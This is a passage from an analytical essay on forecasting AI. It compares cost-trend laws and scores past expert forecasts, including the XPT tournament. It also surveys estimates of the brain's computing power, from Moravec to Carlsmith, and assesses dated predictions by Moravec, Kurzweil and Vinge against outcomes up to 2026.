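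Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess, but were still only slightly better than the Moore's law forecasts.

Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when production departs from its trend. If a boom in demand made chip output double twice as fast as usual, Wright's law would predict costs falling twice as fast, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline. Neither comparison shows which law is right in that case, because production grew steadily in most of the data. It is also uncertain how far higher production causes lower costs, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

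### How experts have done

Technology forecasters mostly predict inventions, which are harder to score than prices. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication were correct, which roughly fits "very likely", but fewer than about half were correct in every other field.

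Albright's explanation is that the trends behind computing, rising capability and falling cost, were already visible in 1967 and then continued. The speed of those trends probably also helped. If a forecaster underestimates by a factor of ten how cheap a component has to become, the innovation arrives less than five years late when costs fall at the transistor's pace. It arrives more than 40 years late when costs fall by 5 percent a year, as they did for many of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data. With a deadline 33 years away, a forecast can still come true after the first delay but not after the second. Forecasters could therefore achieve an 80 percent success rate despite large errors about the hardware itself.

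Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every expert's predicted date would not have helped.

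Other collections of forecasts have done worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies. It suggested that the magazine paid too much attention to new science, and that tracking steady improvement in components such as chips might work better. Extrapolation can also underestimate progress, the opposite of the error in the transistor example. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

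These results support only modest conclusions about experts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and the information needed to check the precise ones was often difficult to find. Muehlhauser adds that very few studies were designed to show which factors made forecasts accurate. Albright's ratings have some of these weaknesses, since a panel had to decide, decades later, what a short description of an innovation had meant.

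### The 2022 tournament

A more recent exercise avoided most of these problems by asking for numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, known as XPT, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They discussed the questions in teams and submitted their last forecasts in October. The institute later scored the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

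Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

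The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million, so after two years the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

Three of the questions were about the price of computing, the amount spent on it in the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each one. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, compares the superforecasters' answers with the assumptions in Cotra's report on biological anchors.

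| Quantity | XPT superforecasters (median) | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 update) |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (2025–2100) |
| Computing bill for the largest training run | $35 million by 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 |
| Time for that bill to double | 8.4 years (2024–2050) | 2.5 years (from 2025) |
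| Time for the compute needed in training to halve | 1.6 years (2024–2030) | 2 to 3.5 years (2025–2100) |

The forecasts in the first row are not quite comparable. The tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay a third to a half as much, which explains most of the gap. The last row compares a narrow test, image classification, with AI in general. Even so, the superforecasters' figure for the price of computing was wrong within months. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOP a dollar could buy was already above their 90 percent interval. Some had worked from old data and unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive.

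Their forecast of spending was also too low by 2023, with more than a year still to run. Many had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, although Hadshar cites estimates that the largest training runs were doubling every 3.6 to 6 months. A doubling time of 8.4 years implies that spending would grow about 8.5-fold between 2024 and 2050. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the same increase would take less than two years. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was more than ten times the cost of the most expensive run known in early 2023, but it still had two years left.

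The superforecasters may be right that spending cannot grow this fast for decades. But *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives their long-run price forecasts little weight because the early ones look so wrong. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing its compute requirement, the median date for transformative AI was about 2090, compared with the 2050 that Cotra gave in 2020. Their forecast of slower spending growth accounted for more of the delay than any other answer.

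## Estimates of how much computing equals a human brain

Most forecasters have based their estimates of the computing requirement, R, on the brain. Researchers pick a part or process of the brain, estimate the computing needed to do the same job, and multiply to get a figure for the whole brain. They cannot measure R directly because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

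Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is simple compared with the rest of the brain's and robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina has about 100 million neurons but sends its output through only a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec judged that the retina handles about ten such million-point images a second, and that a vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

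10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He took the whole brain to have about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step, because it assumes that every cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, which make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this is a slip, because a smaller multiplier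 lowers the estimate to 10¹² or 10¹³.

Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might do more computing for its volume than other tissue, because vision matters so much, or less, because it has to be transparent.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody had such programs for the cortex.

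Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, or about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

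But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had come out at 10¹³, the same check would have required an efficiency of about a third, and at 10¹⁶ about one in 3,000. Either could have seemed plausible too. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, added that "hardly anyone else" could match Kasparov's efficiency, so the fraction has to change from player to player. The figure of 3 million MIPS also applies to only one way of playing chess, because a program with better judgement could examine fewer positions and play as well.

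### How the estimate grew a hundredfold

In the early 1970s Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² per second, which he wrote up in 1974. According to his later account, AI researchers found this horribly pessimistic. Their computers ran at about 10⁶ instructions per second, and his adviser John McCarthy held that such machines were already fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

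In the mid-1980s Moravec based his estimate on the retina instead, scaled it up by number of neurons, and got 10¹³. In 1998 he kept the figure of 10⁹ for the retina but scaled it by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger, and got 10¹⁴. His estimate had risen a hundredfold in about 25 years, and the last tenfold increase came entirely from the change in scaling method.

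### Counting signals at synapses

A more common method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The forecaster multiplies the number of synapses by the signals each receives per second and by the operations needed to handle one signal.

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. Bostrom counted each bit as an operation and rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to use many neurons for the same job, and he took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low end. Sandberg's reply to Moravec counted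 signals between columns of about 100 cortical neurons instead of between single cells, and arrived at 10¹⁶.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed these calculations for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Estimates based on simple synapse counts ranged from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they used different figures for the number of synapses and their firing rates. Because these estimates share a method, their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

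Many of the firing rates also look too high. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse and strongly doubts that it is 100. Using his rates lowers the result of Bostrom's calculation by two to three orders of magnitude, to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil's 2005 book derived 10¹⁴ from a model of how the brain locates sounds. It derived 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, in which 10,000 neurons took about 10⁸ calculations per second. For a simulation detailed enough to copy an individual's personality, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal and arrived at an upper bound of 10¹⁹. The book's estimates therefore differ by a factor of 100,000, partly because copying a particular person is harder than matching human ability.

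### Simulating a brain at different levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom studied that harder task in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For each level of biological detail, they estimated how many things a computer would have to track, how many operations each would need per update, and how many updates it would need per second. A model that lumps neurons into populations has 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They put a network of individually firing neurons at 10¹⁸, although Carlsmith points out that their inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. They estimated 10²² for modelling the electrical state of each small segment of a neuron, 10²⁵ for adding the chemistry inside, and 10⁴³ for tracking individual molecules.

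Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail is needed to emulate a brain. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between modeling individually firing neurons and modeling the chemistry inside them, a range of seven orders of magnitude in computing power. Carlsmith warns that people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample.

A more detailed model of a neuron does not always behave more realistically. The Future of Humanity Institute report cites a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of how many operations different models need to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, needs 1,200 operations and reproduces 19 features of real firing. Izhikevich's simplified model reproduces 21 features with 13 operations.

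### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can, without requiring the computer to work like a brain.

His main method, which he calls mechanistic, refines the synapse count. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per signal to cover learning and other complications. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He then checks whether the same budget would cover computing whether each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, a very simple unit needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, Izhikevich's model 10¹⁵ and a basic Hodgkin–Huxley model 10¹⁷, all within the range.

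A second approach, the functional method, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina differs from other brain tissue and partly because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some neural networks that predict the activity of retinal neurons need far more computing than Moravec's figure of 100 instructions implies.

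The limit method combines the brain's power use, about 20 watts, with Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information. In 2016 Sandberg used these figures to calculate that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second.

Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. AI Impacts estimated how many signals pass between the brain's neurons each second, converted that into arithmetic using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in some ordinary computers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

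Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. The mechanistic range depends heavily on counting computation only when a signal arrives at a synapse. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. One research group trained a neural network to imitate a single detailed model neuron. If every neuron in the brain took as much computing as that network, a whole brain would need 10²¹.

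The method can also overshoot. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip and assumed one operation per transistor per tick would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Synapses may likewise be the wrong parts to count.

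### Estimates since 2020

Recent work mostly reuses these numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶, gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has "no canonical answer". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. Its central value is 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty in either direction.

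The highest recent estimate here comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which proposes a brain-like computer design. It estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Real neurons fire far less often on average, so this method's result is closer to a peak capacity than to what a brain uses.

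| Source | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapse count, with Moravec's figure as the low end | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapse count | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Several methods | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ |
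| Workshop poll reported in 2008 | Emulation of a brain | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Carlsmith's figure, raised | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Brain-like computer design | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |

### The spread in years

In the waiting-time formula, each factor of ten in R adds 1/g years. The next table converts the main ranges into years at three of the growth rates measured earlier.

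| Range of R | Orders of magnitude | Speed of leading AI clusters since 2019 | AI chips per dollar since 2023 | GPUs per dollar, 2006–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 3 | 7 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| Carlsmith, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 4 | 10 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| Workshop poll, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | 7 | 17 years | 40 years | 57 years |
| Lowest to highest, 10¹² to 10²⁵ | 13 | 32 years | 75 years | 106 years |

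Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years to the forecast. That is fair for a single factor of ten, but the workshop's estimates span seven. Their report has computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so that range amounts to between 26 and 45 years.

The real uncertainty is probably wider than the table shows, because the people who made these estimates mostly share a few methods.

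### The supercomputers that passed the estimates

The fastest computers have overtaken most of these figures. Moravec noted that by 2004 several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, passing Moravec's 1998 estimate, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, but neither it nor Blue Gene/L ran anything resembling a human mind. Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

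Lack of access explains part of this, as Moravec had expected. By his account, most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on about one MIPS, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Hardly any AI researchers had 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2000s, so that decade is a poor test of what they could have done with it.

More access might not have helped much. Moravec sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level AI in year 20. If their funders dismiss all but ten and give each of those ten a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Even his own argument therefore also depended on how many experiments engineers would need, and he had no estimate of that number.

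Hanson also argued that Moravec's evidence that ability follows computing power came from chess, vision and speech, fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec conceded that speed is not enough, answering that human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

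Simulations of nervous systems show the same gap. In 2005 Izhikevich ran a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 27 processors, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The connections did not fit in memory, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. A faster computer would have run the same network in real time, but there was no reason to expect it to think, because it lacked the wiring of an actual brain.

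The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better case, because computing speed is clearly not the obstacle. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) states that consumer hardware can easily do the computing. Yet one of the most advanced simulations, BAAIWorm, models 136 of the neurons and reproduces only the worm's zigzag movement towards a chemical. The report attributes this to missing measurements. It estimates that extending one method's predictions of the worm's neural activity from 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, compared with the 284 available.

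### Running a mind and training one

All the estimates above are of the computing speed needed to run a finished mind. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts it after each batch. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more.

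Moravec anticipated the distinction between training a machine mind and running one. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot. But his forecast was for the $1,000 computer that would run the mind, and he did not estimate the total computing that training would take.

That total is large enough to explain most of what happened in the 2000s. *GATE* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would have needed about 1,200 years to do that much computing, and Roadrunner about 300. Both machines were faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but neither could have trained a model like GPT-4 in a researcher's lifetime, even with the algorithms of 2023.

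Running such a model is far cheaper. The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the necessary figures, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its V3 model of late 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses 37 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter to produce a token and six to train on one. Producing 50 tokens a second therefore takes:

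2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 50 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is below every estimate in the table except Moravec's first. Blue Gene/L had enough arithmetic speed to run about 70 copies of V3 at once. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a single copy generating 50 tokens a second would take 28,000 years to use that much.

Today's leading models are more capable than V3 and probably larger. A model with a trillion active parameters, producing 100 tokens a second, would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twice Moravec's 1998 figure and a fifth of Carlsmith's. Their estimates therefore look about right or somewhat high for work that consists of reading and writing. The comparison leaves out some of what a brain does, such as controlling a body, and a company may run thousands of copies of a model on one problem. Memory is a constraint as well as arithmetic. All of V3's parameters have to be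 in memory, which at eight bits each takes 671 gigabytes, or 21 of the graphics cards priced earlier.

The comparison is quite different for training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, and GPT-4's training used about ten times as many. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 3,000 times the brain's 30-year total. The models also need far more data. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 30 years, would read about 4 billion words, and V3's training text contained a few thousand times as many.

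A forecaster who had correctly guessed the speed needed to run a language model would still have been badly wrong about when someone could build one. This is why Cotra's 2020 report used Carlsmith's estimate to help estimate how much computing training would require, instead of comparing it directly with the speed of a computer.

### "Enough, with the right software"

Carlsmith's defence against the supercomputer record is that he never gave a date. He estimates how much computing would suffice "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and states that his figure does not imply human-level AI anytime soon. He compares his estimate to working out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge by studying an old steel bridge. A good answer shows that some number of bricks is enough, but not that fewer would fail or that anyone knows how to build the bridge.

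This reply is sound, and the modest amount of computing needed to run current models supports it. It also makes the estimate very hard to refute. A program that matched people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would confirm the estimate, but repeated failures on faster machines could not count strongly against it, because they might always be due to the software.

Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that the low estimates have another problem as forecasts. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ depends on replacing groups of a thousand neurons with efficient shortcuts. Bostrom wrote that unless engineers can find those shortcuts without first building a whole brain, they will have them only after human-equivalent AI exists. The first such system would then need much more computing than Moravec estimated, and later ones would need less.

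Moravec cannot use Carlsmith's defence as easily, because he gave a date. He told Hanson that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, and expected the software to follow as researchers got faster machines. Language software eventually did, but only once companies could afford training runs that used many orders of magnitude more computing than a $1,000 brain-equivalent machine could supply in a year.

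## Dated predictions of machine intelligence drawn from hardware growth

A forecast of computing power can be used to predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence only if their abilities follow computing power. Moravec, Kurzweil, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Shane Legg all assumed that they would, more or less closely. Each made claims about both hardware and what machines would be able to do, and often only one of the two came true.

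### The argument that hardware sets the pace

Moravec argued in 1998 from examples in robot vision. Programs running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS they could track grey patches well enough to guide a cruise missile, at 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Similarly, good text recognition programs appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared when they passed 100 MIPS. If abilities appear as soon as researchers' machines are fast enough, forecasts of machine speed can be used to predict when AI will gain new abilities.

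The argument also explained AI's poor record. Researchers' computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years because falling prices led to more people having computers rather than to faster computers. A 1-MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 by 1990. After that, the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to transcribe speech and drive cars.

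Moravec's adviser McCarthy thought a lack of ideas was holding AI back, and joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec later blamed the slow years partly on this attitude, which McCarthy and others had passed on to generations of students. Another critic in the same exchange, Wlodzislaw Duch, brought up Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform and had produced little.

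Moravec's examples are suggestive, but he chose them after the fact, and algorithms were improving over the same years. The examples also give the dates of demonstrations, which can come long before a dependable product. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) describes how the experimental car Navlab V steered itself for more than 95 percent of a drive across the United States in 1995, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, with far more computing power in each car.

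### Moravec's dates and his four generations of robots

Moravec's earliest date assumed a project on the scale of Apollo. In 1974 he thought such a project could link a million of Intel's new microprocessors within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and reach 10¹² operations per second. Nobody paid for it, so the date was never tested. His later experience suggests the machine would have been very hard to use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a 4,096-processor Connection Machine and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation.

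By the end of the 1970s Moravec had given up on an AI Apollo project and expected a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. The hardware arrived almost exactly on time. ASCI Red, at the Sandia weapons laboratory, passed 10¹² FLOP/s at the end of 1996. Nobody tried to build a mind on it, because its owners wanted it for nuclear simulations.

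In the mid-1980s he forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. This was too cautious. In 2017 Nvidia was selling a $699 graphics card with a peak of 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

These were good hardware forecasts. Treating the two from the 1970s as dates for AI would have meant expecting thinking machines in about 1984 and 2000.

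In his 1998 book *Robot* and the 1999 article, Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, with the mental powers of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. The article gives 2010 for the lizard-level robots and 2040 for the human-level ones. Moravec had said the sequence would take four decades, which puts the mouse and monkey levels at about 2020 and 2030. The table counts one 32-bit operation as one instruction unless it gives another precision.

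| Generation | Expected | MIPS needed | When $1,000 bought that much | Ability forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 5,000 | Before 2010 | Almost any simple chore, once programmed | Mostly single-purpose machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners |
| Mouse | About 2020 | 100,000 | By 2015 | Learns on the job from reward and penalty | Works in laboratories, rare in homes |
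| Monkey | About 2030 | 5 million | By 2017 | Rehearses tasks in simulation and models people's wishes | Developers train robots in simulation, mostly for narrow skills |
| Human | 2040 | 100 million | By 2026 at 8 bits, not yet at 32 | Abstract reasoning, added to the monkey's skills | Reasoning has arrived without the robot |

The hardware for the first three generations came early, by more than a decade for the monkey-level generation, but the robots did not. Moravec had expected the consumer market to start with a small vacuum cleaner that learned its way around a home and emptied itself at a dock. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, but the early models navigated largely by bumping into things, and the company did not sell one that both mapped the home and emptied itself until 2018. The person-sized robot that dusts and takes out the garbage, predicted for 2010, is still not an ordinary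 product. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it had not learned.

Reasoning was supposed to come last, added to a robot that could already handle objects and understand its owner. Instead, chatbots were holding fluent conversations by the end of 2022, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not. Robots still struggle to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. The most likely reason is that language models could learn from an enormous body of text that people had already written, while no comparable record exists of hands picking things up.

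Moravec's other picture of progress, from 1998, fits what has happened better. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This correctly places mathematics before manual skill. But it places conversation too late, because he expected machines to talk as intelligently as anyone on any subject only when the water had covered the highest peaks.

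He also said it would count against him if robots still lacked a skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Housework may now be such a skill, but the evidence is weak so far because hardware that matches the brain by his estimate has only just become affordable, and only at low precision. His date for a robot with human intellect is still 14 years away. The "AI around 2020" that he mentioned to one of his critics was too early by at least several years.

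### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter of predictions for each of these years. Its early hardware predictions were fairly accurate, but later ones were far off. For 2009 he predicted a $1,000 personal computer that did a trillion calculations per second, which was correct if the graphics card counts. He also predicted supercomputers that did 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. The fastest supercomputer in 2009 was about eleven times slower, and the top machine on the TOP500 list passed that speed in 2013.

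Kurzweil's book predicted that a $4,000 device would match the brain's computing power by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with Apple's iMac Pro, which performed 11 trillion operations per second, and estimates that it fell short by a factor of about 1,000, though the factor is closer to 1,800. The best graphics cards that the same money could buy in 2019 would have reduced the factor to a few hundred at 32-bit precision. The book also predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of a thousand brains in 2029. Current hardware at that price is tens of thousands of times too slow, even at 4-bit precision.

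Most assessments of Kurzweil have graded all his predictions together, and the grades vary widely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split his chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, counting as correct any that came true by 2011. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded more harshly. In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 and found about half of them plainly false. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked the Wikipedia list that an admiring article had cited to support the claim that Kurzweil was 86 percent accurate.

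| Who graded | What they graded | Share right or partly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94 percent |
| Kurzweil, in a wider count | 147 predictions | 86 percent |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42 percent |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30 percent |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24 percent |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7 percent |

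IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring "a difficult and contentious exercise", and the table supports this. Some predictions were nearly certain to come true. For example, one volunteer marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting intelligent roads for long-distance travel, then right for adding that local roads would still be conventional. Many other predictions are right or wrong together because they all depend on the same growth in computing. Armstrong and colleagues still thought 42 percent was impressive for ten-year predictions that were often quite specific, and I agree. They were less impressed by how Kurzweil graded himself, which suggested that he used feedback poorly.

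Luu blames the failed predictions on extending curves without asking what produced them. Kurzweil expected accelerating growth in computer performance when, as Luu recalls, even undergraduate classes were discussing the coming end of Dennard scaling.

A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that Kurzweil's software predictions did better than his hardware ones. Carbon-nanotube chips were still far off in 2020, but live captions, translation apps and widespread neural networks had arrived within a few years of his predicted dates. If machine ability depended on cheap hardware as closely as he believed, the software should have been late too.

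Kurzweil's best-known prediction about what machines will be able to do is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When the researchers had told the model to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, a much harder test. Even so, with three years left, this prediction looks likely to come true or nearly so, while his hardware prediction for the same year will miss by a factor of about 10,000.

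### Vinge's window and Legg's distribution

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady progress of hardware. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

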